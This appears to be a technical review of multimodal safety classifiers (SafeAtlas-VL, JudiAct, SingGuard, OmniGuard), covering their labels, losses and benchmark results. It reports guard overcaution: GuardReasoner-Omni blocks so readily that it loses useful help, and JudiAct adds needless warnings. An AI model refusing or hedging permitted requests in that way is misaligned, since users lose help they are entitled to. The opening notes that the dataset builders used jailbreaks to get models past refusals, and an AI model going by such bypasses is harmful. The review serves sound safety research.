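SafeAtlas-VL, released in August 2026, is a training set of 1.5 million items with five ordered levels of risk. Wang and colleagues built it by collecting and generating images, then having language models write up to four requests about each image and four answers to each request. Some of their instructions to the models were jailbreaks, because the models would otherwise have refused to write enough harmful text.

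Each item has one judgment, either of an image (228,727 items), of a request given its image (528,916) or of an answer given both (745,641). A guard trained on these items can therefore label an image safe, the request about it unsafe and the answer safe.

The levels for requests and answers come from three guards. Qwen3Guard has three possible verdicts, including a middle tier called "controversial", while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 have two each, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Wang and colleagues ran the guards on validation items from two public benchmarks, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, and counted how often the benchmark label was "unsafe" for each combination. They then grouped combinations with similar rates.

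| Level | Requests the benchmarks call unsafe | Answers the benchmarks call unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| 2. Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| 3. Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| 4. Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| 5. Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

The lowest and highest levels require all three guards to agree, so the scale measures how confident a panel would be that an item breaks the rules rather than how much damage the item could do. A crude insult that every guard flags is rated level 5, but a vaguely worded question about poisoning a water supply could split the guards and be rated level 3.

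The method also handles combined risk badly. Qwen3Guard processes only text, so it receives the words "I want to fly" without the rooftop photo and will probably label them safe. If it does, the item can't reach level 5 even if the other two guards flag the pair, because that level requires a unanimous vote.

Wang and colleagues labeled images differently. They had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each assign a level to every image, and they dropped any image on which the models disagreed instead of placing it in the middle of the scale.

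### From level probabilities to a risk score

An ordinary classifier treats the five levels as unrelated names, so mistaking level 5 for level 4 costs as much as mistaking it for level 1. SafeAtlas Guard, the family of guards trained on the dataset, avoids this with a cumulative ordinal head. This small output layer computes a single number r for the item and compares it with four learned cut points, β₁ < β₂ < β₃ < β₄. The probability that the item lies above level k is

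P(level > k) = σ(r − βₖ)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the chance of each level.

Suppose the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.25. The chance of level 1 is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, the chance of level 2 is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, and levels 3, 4 and 5 get 0.20, 0.35 and 0.25. Level 4 is the most likely, so it becomes the predicted level. The average level is

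1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.25 = 3.60

and the guard rescales this to run from 0 to 100:

risk score = 100 × (3.60 − 1) / 4 = 65

Another item with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40 would also get level 4, but its score would be about 80. A moderation team could use the scores to decide which of the two to review first.

In training, the loss is the average cross-entropy over the four cut points:

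L = ¼ Σₖ [−qₖ log pₖ − (1 − qₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

Here pₖ is the guard's probability that the item is above level k, and qₖ is the target. With a hard label of 4, the targets would be 1, 1, 1 and 0. Since the borders between levels are blurred, Wang and colleagues spread each label over its neighbours in a bell shape. A label of 4 puts 54% of the weight on level 4, 22% on each of levels 3 and 5, and most of the rest on level 2, which gives targets of about 1.00, 0.98, 0.76 and 0.22. The loss grows as the label gets further from the guard's prediction, so for the first item above it is 0.36 if the label is level 4, 0.44 if it is level 3 and 1.22 if it is level 1.

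### How well the levels hold up

The largest SafeAtlas Guard, with eight billion parameters, predicts the exact machine-made label for 71.5% of held-out items and comes within one level for 96.6%. When five people assigned levels to 600 items, the dataset's labels matched the people's most common choice only 52.5% of the time. The guard, though trained on those labels, matched it 59.8% of the time, perhaps because training averaged out some of the machine judges' individual errors.

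When two items' scores differed by 50 points or more, annotators picked the higher-scoring one as riskier in 96.6% of pairs. When the scores differed by less than five points, they did so in only 34.4% of pairs and judged many of the others equal. Sorting a queue by score is therefore useful for coarse ranking, but a small gap, such as 62 versus 65, doesn't reliably show which item is riskier.

On 11 outside tests, the largest guard averaged an F1 of 81.2%, compared with 76.8% for GuardReasoner-VL-3B, the best earlier guard that can handle all 11. The largest guard also averaged 83.7% on the four text-only tests, although every item in its training set includes an image.

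Part of that lead comes from how Wang and colleagues turned scores into yes/no verdicts. They used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each test. The threshold was 20 for seven of the 11 tests and 65 for OpenAI Moderation, so an item that scores 50 is safe on OpenAI Moderation and unsafe on the other ten tests. The rival guards had to use their built-in decision rules. When SafeAtlas Guard output only one of the five level names, without a score, it averaged between 77.9% and 78.7% depending on model size, only one or two points ahead of GuardReasoner-VL-3B.

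The same paper's comparison of five-level and two-level training appears to be the strongest evidence for finer labels, but it mixes the value of finer labels with the value of harder examples. The two-level versions averaged about 68%, roughly ten points lower, but their training data included only levels 1 and 5 and so excluded the disputed items. Keeping every item and rounding its level to safe or unsafe would have separated the two effects. Within the five-level versions, a score computed from the probabilities of the five level names reached 79.6 to 80.9%, compared with 80.4 to 81.2% for the ordinal head with softened labels, so the special loss function seems to add little to the average.

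### Allow, warn, review or refuse

A severity score of 65 still doesn't specify what the assistant should do. In November 2026, He and colleagues, whose paired image-and-request sets were described earlier, replaced the severity scale with four actions.

| Action | For a user's request | For a proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Help as normal | Send it unchanged |
| Warn | Help, with a necessary warning or limit | Revise it and keep the useful part |
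| Review | Ask for a missing fact or check it | Hold it for verification |
| Refuse | Decline | Block it |

Their main example is a user who asks where the elevator is and sends a photo showing flames and smoke. Directions to the elevator could get the user killed, and a flat refusal would give them no help. The assistant should warn the user about the fire and explain how to get out safely. The photo also shows a fire extinguisher with an illegible label. A question about the extinguisher calls for review, because the assistant needs to know which chemical it contains and what kinds of fire it is rated for before recommending it.

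The two cases could easily get the same severity score, even though the fire is an established hazard and the assistant has no confirmation of what the extinguisher contains.

To record the grounds for each action, He and colleagues label five dimensions:

- visible evidence of risk in the image, or in text within it
- risk that arises from the image and request together
- malicious or evasive intent
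- what the applicable rules require
- harmful content in the answer itself

The first four apply to requests and the last to answers. For each dimension, annotators mark whether the check is relevant, whether the evidence for it is available, and whether there is a risk. They can mark any of the three as "uncertain".

Two people independently chose an action for each of 27,819 items and agreed on 85.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.755. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement. Further reviewers voted on the final label for disputed items without knowing who had proposed which option.

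The training set has 20,126 items, and the test set, JudiBench, has 5,274. He and colleagues used the training set to train JudiAct, a guard built on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-4B. JudiAct first writes three short notes: a fact from the source, a condition on the help, and a link between a fact and a rule. It then reads the notes with the original input and fills in the labels and action by comparing the scores of the permitted words.

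| F1 on JudiBench | Requests, Qwen3-VL-4B | Requests, JudiAct | Answers, Qwen3-VL-4B | Answers, JudiAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 71.7% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| Warn | 6.2% | 76.2% | 1.1% | 67.7% |
| Review | 27.4% | 61.3% | 17.9% | 46.3% |
| Refuse | 70.1% | 80.8% | 67.1% | 80.5% |
| Average | 43.8% | 75.3% | 42.5% | 71.2% |

Most of the gain is in the warn and review actions. The base model, which had not been trained to tell the actions apart, rarely chose these two correctly. The five dimensions and the notes add little to the scores. A version trained only on actions averaged 73.8% on requests and 69.9% on answers, within 1.5 points of the full system. The dimensions and notes may be most useful to an operator as a record for an auditor. Producing that record is slow, with a median of 4.5 seconds per decision, or 9.7 seconds when JudiAct also marked the evidence in the text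 and image.

### One sling, two photos and two requests

In one of the two-by-two sets, which He and colleagues call quartets, the photos show two sections of a lifting sling, and only one is visibly frayed. The user wants either to hoist a crate with the sling or to use it in a lesson with no load.

| Risk from the combination | Hoisting a crate | Lesson with no load |
|---|---|---|
| Frayed section in the photo | Yes | No |
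| Other section in the photo | No | No |

If yes is 1 and no is 0, the interaction is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. A nonzero value means that switching the request changes the risk by a different amount for each photo. The action doesn't always follow the risk label. Hoisting with the undamaged section in view still calls for a warning, because the user should check the whole sling before loading it.

JudiBench has 120 quartets with settled risk labels, half of them with an interaction. JudiAct got all four risk labels right in 39 quartets and the base model in only one, partly because the base model answered "uncertain" for 389 of the 480 combinations. JudiAct had a smaller lead on actions, getting all four right in 49 quartets to the base model's 27. In the 60 quartets with an interaction, JudiAct got all four actions right in 20, the base model in 18, and the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, which also lacked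 JudiAct's training, in 22.

Separate pairs, in which only the image or the request changes, gave a similar result. JudiAct chose the correct action for both items in 83 of 170 pairs, the same number as its base model, and a rule that always answers "allow" would get 81. JudiAct did better than the base model on the 89 pairs where at least one item needed an intervention, with 31 right against six, but worse on the 81 pairs where both items were harmless, with 52 right against 77. Nearly all its errors on harmless items were unnecessary warnings, and it withheld help on only three of 119 such items.

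### Whether four actions lead to better answers

He and colleagues also evaluated the answers users would receive. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote all the answers, with different guards placed before or after it. When JudiAct returned "warn", the model wrote a cautious answer or revised its draft. Guards with only two verdicts could pass an answer or replace it with a refusal. The table gives the results for guards placed before the answer, and higher scores are better.

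| Guard | Nine benchmarks | Five tests of blocking harm | Four tests of useful help in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.4% | 80.8% | 68.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-Eco-3B | 77.5% | 85.1% | 68.0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 72.8% | 92.7% | 47.8% |
| JudiAct | 78.9% | 86.2% | 69.8% |

Because GuardReasoner-Omni can only block and does so readily, it stopped the most harm but lost so much useful help that its average was barely better than having no guard. JudiAct had the best average and cut the success rate of attacks on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images, from 40.8% to 25.3%.

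JudiAct's lead over the best two-verdict guard is only 1.4 points, though, and 0.9 when the guards check finished answers. On SIUO, the benchmark of combined risks, 47.3% of answers were both safe and useful with no guard, compared with 43.7% when JudiAct ran before the model answered. In simulated household tasks, JudiAct caught 84% of unsafe instructions when it checked finished answers, but the share of safe instructions handled correctly fell from 97.6% to 36.6%. Running it before the answer gave a better balance, with 63.4% of unsafe instructions caught and 69.0% of safe ones handled correctly.

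JudiAct is also not the best choice for an operator who only wants a yes/no verdict. It averaged an F1 of 74.6% on three public benchmarks, with allow and warn counted as safe, while Mistral AI's Shieldstral averaged 76.1%.

### Guards that learn one policy too well

All these labels depend on a policy. A guard may keep applying the policy it was trained on after the policy changes, a problem Mistral AI tried to prevent in Shieldstral.

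*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, presented by Piao, Yan and colleagues at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, studies how image guards handle changing policies. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, compares edited images under different policies. According to Bai and colleagues' summary, the paper found that guards trained on one fixed policy can overfit its rules and do worse when the policy changes. The paper's own guard, SafeGuard-VL, is rewarded during training for following the policy it receives, which helped it transfer to new rules.

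SafeGuard-VL can adapt to different policies, but it isn't a strong guard for conversations. In tests by Bai and colleagues, it averaged an F1 of 78.9% on images alone but 63.5% on images with text, slightly below the 64.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B, which wasn't trained as a guard. Those tests use fixed labels, so they don't measure how well SafeGuard-VL adapts to policies, which is what it was built to do.

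The same tests show a direct sign of overfitting in another guard, GuardReasoner-VL. On items whose correct label depends on newly supplied rules, it was right 61.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without its extensive safety training. The comparison is rough because the two have different base models, but that training had not made GuardReasoner-VL better than the general model at following new rules.

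### SingGuard: the same item under edited rules

SingGuard, which Ant Group released in June 2026, lets operators supply their own rules at run time. It comes in three sizes and checks text, images and combinations of the two. It uses a default taxonomy unless the operator supplies a policy, which replaces the default entirely. Anything that policy doesn't cover counts as safe.

Like Inan and colleagues with Llama Guard, Bai and colleagues relabelled training items to fit altered policies. They left rules out, widened or narrowed them, added exemptions, and changed how much evidence a rule required. For example, a photo of a handgun for sale might break a rule against weapons, then become acceptable when the rule exempts licensed dealers. A harmless photo of a football crowd could become unsafe under a new rule against showing spectators' faces. Some training examples showed the full policy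 and others a single rule, and the researchers varied the titles, order and wording so that the guard couldn't rely on them.

Their benchmark, SingGuard-Bench, has 56,340 items, of which 2,000 test how models handle changing rules. These fall into four equal groups, depending on whether the item is unsafe under the default taxonomy and whether one of the new rules bans it. Every item comes with two to four irrelevant rules as distractors.

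SingGuard's main reported result is an accuracy of 0.7415, compared with 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B without guard training. Qwen3-32B, a larger general model that reasons before it answers, reached 0.7085, about three points below SingGuard. A guard that called everything safe would score 0.5.

The four groups are more informative than the average. The table converts their accuracies into the share of items each model flagged.

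| Item under the default taxonomy | Item under the new rules | Flagged by Qwen3-VL-8B | Flagged by SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Banned | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Banned | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Unsafe | Permitted | 26.2% | 27.8% |
| Safe | Permitted | 5.6% | 8.4% |

A rule that bans an item raises SingGuard's flagging rate by about 48 points, compared with 29 for Qwen3-VL-8B. But SingGuard still flags items that are unsafe by default about 19 points more often than other items, whether or not the new rules ban them. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average gap is 17 or 18 points. Training made SingGuard more responsive to new rules without weakening the effect of the default ones. Some of the gap could come from the items themselves, if rules against ordinarily harmless content are harder to apply.

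At this level of accuracy, an operator who bans something new would miss 43% of the violations that are harmless under the default taxonomy. An operator who lifts a ban would still see 28% of the newly permitted items flagged, slightly more than with the untrained model. That may be good enough to decide which items people review first, but an operator couldn't rely on it to enforce a new rule on the day it takes effect.

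Rules that don't say whether the content they describe is unsafe make matters worse. In one of Bai and colleagues' sample outputs, the policy lists "Wildlife in Aquatic or Semi-Aquatic Environments" and the input is a photo of a rhinoceros near water. SingGuard labels the photo safe, with the explanation that it fits the description but nothing in the policy makes such a photo unsafe. This reading is sensible, but it would let the photo through even if the operator had listed the topic in order to ban it.

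JudiBench includes a smaller test of the same ability, with 24 pairs of cases in which a change to a rule changes the correct action. JudiAct got both actions right in 20 pairs, compared with four for its base model. This is weaker evidence than SingGuard's 2,000 items because there are so few pairs and the rules are written in the same style as the training rules.

SingGuard scores much higher on other parts of its own benchmark. The largest version has an F1 of 99.4% on ordinary items with images and text. Bai and colleagues made some of their training data in much the same way as the test items, so this figure may not carry over to another company's traffic. On attacks that split a harmful request between image and text, the versions with two and eight billion parameters scored 91.6% and 90.5%, while the middle-sized version scored 74.9%.

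### Fast, slow and hybrid verdicts

SingGuard has three modes. In fast mode, it outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and the name of the broken rule. In slow mode, it gives an initial verdict, works through the rules one by one, marks each as hit, not hit or not applicable, and then gives a final answer. In hybrid mode, it compares the scores of "safe" and "unsafe", as a label-only guard does, and stops after the first word if the probability of the more likely label reaches a threshold the operator sets. Otherwise, it continues in slow mode.

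| Mode | Accuracy on changing rules | Average F1, images with text | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 72.0% | 90.2% | 0.43 |
| Hybrid | 73.8% | 90.9% | 0.67 |
| Slow | 74.2% | 91.0% | 7.28 |

Hybrid mode keeps most of the slow mode's advantage in a fraction of the time. If its first step takes about as long as fast mode, the timings imply that only around 3% of items went on to the slow stage. But hybrid mode relies on the guard's confidence to identify verdicts that might be wrong, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this confidence may be badly calibrated on unfamiliar data.

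When a model gives its verdict before its reasoning, the verdict can bias the reasoning. A language model writes each word based on the words before it, so after "safe" it may simply produce reasons why the item is safe. Bai and colleagues tried to reduce this bias in the second stage of training, using reinforcement learning. As with Yang and colleagues' video guard, training favours the better-scoring of several outputs for the same item. Each output scores 0.8 for the right final verdict and 0.2 for naming the right rule.

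An output can open with "safe", then find a broken rule and correctly end with "unsafe". It earns the full reward, so ordinary training would make every word in it more likely, including the mistaken opening. Bai and colleagues therefore exclude the first word from the update, so the reward affects only the reasoning and the final answer.

The second stage raised accuracy on changing rules from 70.9% to 74.2%. It is unclear how much the exclusion contributed, because this stage also used a mix of examples weighted towards changing rules, and Bai and colleagues don't report a version trained the same way without the exclusion.

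Long policies slow a guard down too. Bai and colleagues found that SingGuard was more reliable when it checked one rule at a time, but 30 rules would then take 30 passes. They instead put the content first and all the rules after it in a single pass, and block attention between the rules, as SafeWatch does. With 30 rules, this made the smallest version more than five times as fast.

### What finer labels cost

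People disagree more when they have more labels to choose from. JudiBench's two annotators disagreed on 14.5% of actions. Of these disagreements, 36% were between allow and warn, the most common pair, and only 2% were between allow and refuse. If allow and warn had counted as one label, and review and refuse as another, the annotators would have disagreed on only 8.2% of actions.

Finer labels also leave fewer examples of each kind. Only 132 of JudiBench's 2,903 test answers call for review, and JudiAct does worst on that action.

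Combining datasets also becomes harder. SafeAtlas-VL puts copyright infringement under violation of personal property, SingGuard puts it under cybersecurity and information manipulation, and JudiBench has a separate rule for intellectual property. SafeAtlas-VL treats animal abuse as a kind of illegal activity, while SingGuard makes it a top-level category. SingGuard's default taxonomy also treats some political advocacy and malicious caricatures of leaders as unsafe, content that many operators elsewhere would want to allow.

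Bai and colleagues had to reconcile such differences to build their training set. They matched each dataset's categories to their own using rules set by hand, had a language model check every item, and relabelled those that failed. They then had several models judge whether each item was safe, and discarded any on which the models disagreed. On a set labelled by people, the process's safe/unsafe labels were correct more than 90% of the time. They give no such figure for the category labels.

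Labels for content between safe and unsafe are particularly easy to confuse. "Borderline" in Palaskar and colleagues' VLSU benchmark means that content touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent. "Controversial" in Qwen3Guard means that the verdict depends on the context or application. Level 3 in SafeAtlas-VL means that three guards were split, and "review" in JudiBench means that someone needs to find a missing fact. A history question about a massacre could be borderline in VLSU and need no review under JudiBench's rules, so a developer who merged the four labels into one would be training a guard on examples labelled by four different criteria.

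## Training on explanations written by larger models

A training label marks an item as unsafe and may identify the rule it breaks, but it does not specify which details make the item unsafe. If the only target for the rooftop photo and "I want to fly" is the word "unsafe", the example does not show whether the drop or the colour of the sky is the reason. Developers can add that information by having a larger model write a critique that justifies the label, then training the guard to produce both the critique and the verdict.

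OmniGuard, which comes in versions with three and seven billion parameters, applies this method to all four modalities.

### How OmniGuard's training examples are made

Zhu and colleagues started from public datasets that already had a verdict for each item and one or more categories for the unsafe ones. They report over 210,000 items in total, although the training counts they list add up to 249,910. Three larger or more specialised teacher models wrote the critiques.

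| Input | Training items | Share | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 149,034 | 59.6% | gpt-oss-120b |
| Video | 60,340 | 24.1% | Qwen3-VL-235B |
| Audio | 23,617 | 9.5% | Kimi-Audio-7B |
| Image | 14,679 | 5.9% | Qwen3-VL-235B |
| Image with text | 2,240 | 0.9% | Qwen3-VL-235B |

Each teacher receives the item, the policy, the correct verdict and any violated categories, and explains why that verdict is right. For the rooftop message, it might write that the person is standing at the edge of a roof, so "fly" suggests jumping.

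In this form of distillation, the answers come from the datasets and the teacher supplies only the reasons, whereas in many other forms the smaller model copies the teacher's answers. A teacher can therefore be useful even if it classifies poorly. Kimi-Audio-7B has an average F1 of about 57% on the two audio test sets when it classifies the clips itself, while the larger OmniGuard model, which was trained on Kimi-Audio's critiques, reaches 65.8%.

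The guard's output has three parts:

f(x | G) = (y, c, e)

where x is the item, G is the policy, y is the verdict, c is the set of violated categories and e is the critique. The training loss has a term for each:

L = L_verdict + L_categories + L_critique

Each term falls as the guard gives a higher probability to the correct output.

### How a long critique outweighs the verdict

Zhu and colleagues train with ordinary next-token prediction. The loss for each token in the target output is −log p, where p is the probability the guard gave that token. Without extra weights, the formula's three terms add up to the summed loss of all the tokens, so the longest part of the output usually contributes the most to the total, even though the formula seems to weight the verdict and the critique equally.

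The table uses invented but plausible numbers for one training example. The guard gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69.

| Part | Tokens | Average loss per token | Total loss | Share of the total | Share if each part is averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.4% | 31.5% |
| Categories | 9 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Critique | 190 | 1.00 | 190.00 | 97.3% | 45.7% |

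The guard is no better than a coin flip on this verdict, but the verdict makes up less than 1% of the loss. Training could reduce the total loss much more by improving the wording of the critique than by correcting the verdict.

Token counts alone somewhat exaggerate the problem. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that loss is spread very unevenly across long reasoning texts, with many routine tokens adding little. If 150 of the 190 critique tokens were easy to predict and had a loss of just 0.02 each, the verdict's share of the loss would still rise only from 0.4% to 1.4%.

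One possible remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to average the loss within each part before adding the parts. Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Balanced Thinking* on models that reason about images before answering. In one dataset, the reasoning was about 150 times as long as the answer. They averaged the loss on each part separately and gradually halved the weight on the reasoning during training. Accuracy was 0.2 to 2.4 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons. The tests were science and diagram questions, so the gain for a guard model could differ. Zhu and colleagues add their three terms without weights.

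### Why an explanation after the verdict can still help

The template that Zhu and colleagues gave the teachers puts the safety assessment first, then the categories, then the explanation. OmniGuard's output follows the same order, so the critique comes too late to change the verdict. If OmniGuard labels the rooftop message safe and then mentions the drop in its critique, the label is still "safe". *SCOTT* (2023), which deals with question answering, argues for putting the explanation first because an explanation written after the answer has no effect on the decision.

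OmniGuard gives its verdict on the first line, so an operator who needs only the verdict can stop it there and get the same result much sooner. Zhu and colleagues call the full output "slow thinking" and list the added delay as a limitation. Because the explanation comes after the verdict, the extra time doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

Training on critiques can still improve verdicts, because the same weights produce both. To predict the words "edge of a roof", the network has to represent the edge in the vectors it computes from the photo, and it also uses those vectors for the verdict. A network trained only to predict "unsafe" could rely on any feature that tends to accompany unsafe items, even an accidental one such as image size in MSSBench.

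The best evidence for this explanation comes from outside safety research. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three language models, each with about two billion parameters or fewer, on three sets of commonsense questions. A larger model had written an explanation for each correct answer. The table shows their results averaged over all three models and question sets.

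| Training target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.9% |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 73.2% |
| Explanation with its words shuffled, then answer | 32.7% |
| Answer, then explanation with its words shuffled | 72.0% |

Explanations helped more when they came after the answer in the training examples than before it, even though the models could not then use them when answering. Explanations placed after the answer helped almost as much when their words were shuffled, so the models can't have been learning mainly from the explanations' logic. Keeping only the few words with the most influence on the answer also worked about as well as the full text.

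If safety critiques work in the same way, they act as extra labels that name things such as a gun, a pill or the edge of a roof. In that case, better verdicts after training on critiques would not show that the guard had learned to reason about safety. The result may not fully apply to guards, which are larger than these models and do a different task.

### What the critiques added to OmniGuard

Zhu and colleagues compared the seven-billion-parameter OmniGuard with its base model, Qwen2.5-Omni, and with a version fine-tuned only on labels. The table gives average F1 for each modality.

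| Test sets | Base model | Label-only training | Training with critiques | Gain from critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 1.5 points |
| Image | 56.3% | 74.0% | 75.2% | 1.2 points |
| Video | 66.5% | 79.8% | 81.4% | 1.6 points |
| Audio | 54.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% | 2.1 points |

Training on labels alone produced almost nine tenths of the improvement over the base model. Adding critiques helped in every modality, so the gain is less likely to be pure chance, but the differences are small and Zhu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. For comparison, OmniGuard's accuracy on the 1,945 MuTox clips has a standard error of about one percentage point from sampling alone.

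The image gain may be even smaller than reported. The main results give the seven-billion-parameter guard an F1 of 74.9% on images and the three-billion-parameter one 75.2%, so the comparison with label-only training may have used the wrong figure. If so, the gain is 0.9 points.

OmniGuard compares well with much larger general models. On text it matches Qwen3-235B, which has an average F1 of 77.1%, and on images it roughly matches its teacher, Qwen3-VL-235B, at 75.2%. On video it leads that teacher by almost nine points. The label-only version would also have come close on text and images and led on video, so these results are mostly evidence for the benefit of fine-tuning on safety data rather than of training on critiques.

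Zhu and colleagues' list of datasets gives the same number of test items as training items for all three image sets. For the dataset that Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built for *LlavaGuard*, it gives 4,571 for both, but that is the size of the training set, and the test set has 824 images. This is probably a copying error, but if Zhu and colleagues had tested on training images, their image scores would be too high.

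The smaller OmniGuard has a reported accuracy of 82.0% and F1 of 92.3% on SafeWatch-Bench. The two figures can't describe the same set of verdicts. Even if every correct verdict were on a harmful video, an accuracy of 82.0% would limit F1 to 2 × 0.82 / (2 × 0.82 + 0.18), or 90.1%.

### Gains on combined inputs

The two kinds of training differed more clearly on inputs that combine modalities. Training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the base model on Video-SafetyBench, which pairs videos with text, and on AIAH, which pairs audio with text. Training with critiques raised accuracy on both, and on MM-SafetyBench, which pairs images with text. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on labels alone does not generalise well to complex cases across modalities.

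The tests don't establish this result, which would be important for combined risk. Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy for these three sets, as they do for benchmarks that contain no safe items. On a benchmark with no safe items, a guard that flags more of everything scores higher.

The training data could encourage this, because all 2,240 of OmniGuard's image-and-text training pairs come from VLSBench, which has no safe pairs. A guard could fit them perfectly by flagging every image-and-text pair. Testing it on safe pairs too, such as "I want to fly" with the traveller at the airport, would show whether it had learned to combine the two inputs or just to flag any pair.

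### Earlier guards trained on critiques

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had already used the method for text in *ShieldLM*. People labelled about 14,000 answers from chat assistants, GPT-4 wrote an analysis to justify each label, and ShieldLM learned to give a verdict followed by an analysis. The table shows how changes to the training affected ShieldLM's accuracy.

| Change to training | ShieldLM's own test set | Red Team | Implicit Toxicity | DiaSafety |
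|---|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis | −3.7 points | −5.3 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Analysis before the verdict | −3.5 points | −6.0 | −4.7 | −15.6 |
| Analyses from GPT-3.5, a weaker teacher | −0.4 points | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

Analyses helped more here than critiques did in OmniGuard. Placing them before the verdict removed the benefit and made results on DiaSafety considerably worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the guard couldn't reproduce GPT-4's analyses accurately enough, so its own analysis sometimes led to a wrong verdict.

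OmniGuard's direct predecessor is ThinkGuard, a text guard by three of the same researchers. In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave human labels from the BeaverTails dataset to two teacher models, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and asked them to explain the labels. Their template is nearly identical to OmniGuard's. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to give its verdict in one turn and its critique in the next, so an operator can skip the second turn. The loss has one part for the label and one for the critique.

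| F1 | Label-only training | ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7% | 82.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| ToxicChat | 56.0% | 63.5% |

Critiques slightly lowered F1 on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, and raised it substantially on two of the three other sets. Critiques may keep a guard from relying on quirks of its training set, which would explain this pattern, but the lack of any gain on OpenAI Moderation is evidence against this.

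ThinkGuard's headline result, a 16-point gain in accuracy over Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, is weak evidence that training on critiques helps, because label-only training on the same data improved accuracy by 13.9 points.

Wen and colleagues also found that putting the verdict before the explanation worked better. With 15,000 training examples, accuracy on BeaverTails was 81.2% with the verdict first, 78.1% with the explanation first, and 79.1% with training on labels alone. Like ShieldLM's results, these come from supervised fine-tuning alone, whereas many guards that reason before the verdict also use reinforcement learning.

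### Leaving one modality out of training

A critique describes a risk in words whether the risk came in a photo or a recording, so training on some modalities might improve a guard's verdicts on others. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained four versions of OmniGuard, each without one modality. The table compares F1 on a modality with and without that modality in the training data. It also includes the base model's scores from the main results for reference.

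| Modality tested | Base model | Left out of training | Included in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6% | 84.7% | 88.1% |
| Image | 56.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% |
| Video | 66.5% | 76.6% | 78.9% |
| Audio | 54.8% | 65.1% | 64.6% |

Leaving out text, images or video lowered F1 by 1.5 to 3.4 points, while leaving out audio did not lower it. Zhu and colleagues report average F1 scores of 81.8% for included modalities and 79.4% for omitted ones, but these match the averages calculated without audio. Counting audio lowers the averages to about 77.5% and 75.8% and narrows the gap from 2.4 points to 1.7.

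The text row probably contains another mistake. Its F1 of 88.1% is 11 points higher than the fully trained guard's, while its accuracy of 80.1% is eight points lower. Swapping the two columns would bring both figures much closer to the main results. F1 on text would then be 80.1% with text in the training data and 77.4% without it, so leaving text out would still lower F1 only slightly.

The comparison with the base model suggests that a lot of the training transfers to images. A guard that never trained on the image datasets still gained about 20 points on images. Qwen2.5-Omni could already process images, so it probably lacked the ability to recognize unsafe content, or just the tendency to flag it. Text and video examples can teach both.

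However, the modalities overlap, which makes this an easy test of transfer. A guard trained without the image datasets still trains on images, in the frames of tens of thousands of video clips. About 42% of the audio training clips are WildGuardMix prompts read by a synthetic voice, and the text data includes 86,759 items from the same source. A guard that can process speech can apply much of what it learned from the written prompts to the spoken ones.

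Zhu and colleagues found the same link in the other direction, as the version trained without text did worse on the spoken WildGuardMix test. This result lowered the average for guards trained on audio, which explains why leaving audio out seemed to help. They report no label-only version of this experiment, so it is also unclear whether critiques contributed to the transfer.

### What teachers pass on

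A teacher model that receives the label will usually justify it, whether or not it is correct. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to ride the subway without paying and an assistant explains how. BeaverTails puts this in a category that combines violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. Aiding and abetting fits well enough, but the DeepSeek teacher also gives a rationale for violence. It classifies fare evasion as theft and adds that someone who gets caught might resist, so a guard trained on this critique would learn to associate fare evasion with violence.

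A critique can make a wrong label more harmful. In label-only training, a wrong verdict adds one wrong token to the target, but with a critique it may add a couple of hundred tokens arguing for the wrong conclusion. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a guard can inherit biases and inconsistencies from critiques that are incomplete or don't fit the policy.

Helff and colleagues found that a teacher model given an image and a policy but no label often wrote incoherent explanations or ignored the policy. They therefore gave the model a form with the rating and category already filled in and had it write the explanation. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which covers long conversations with images, also generates its explanations from labels that annotators chose.

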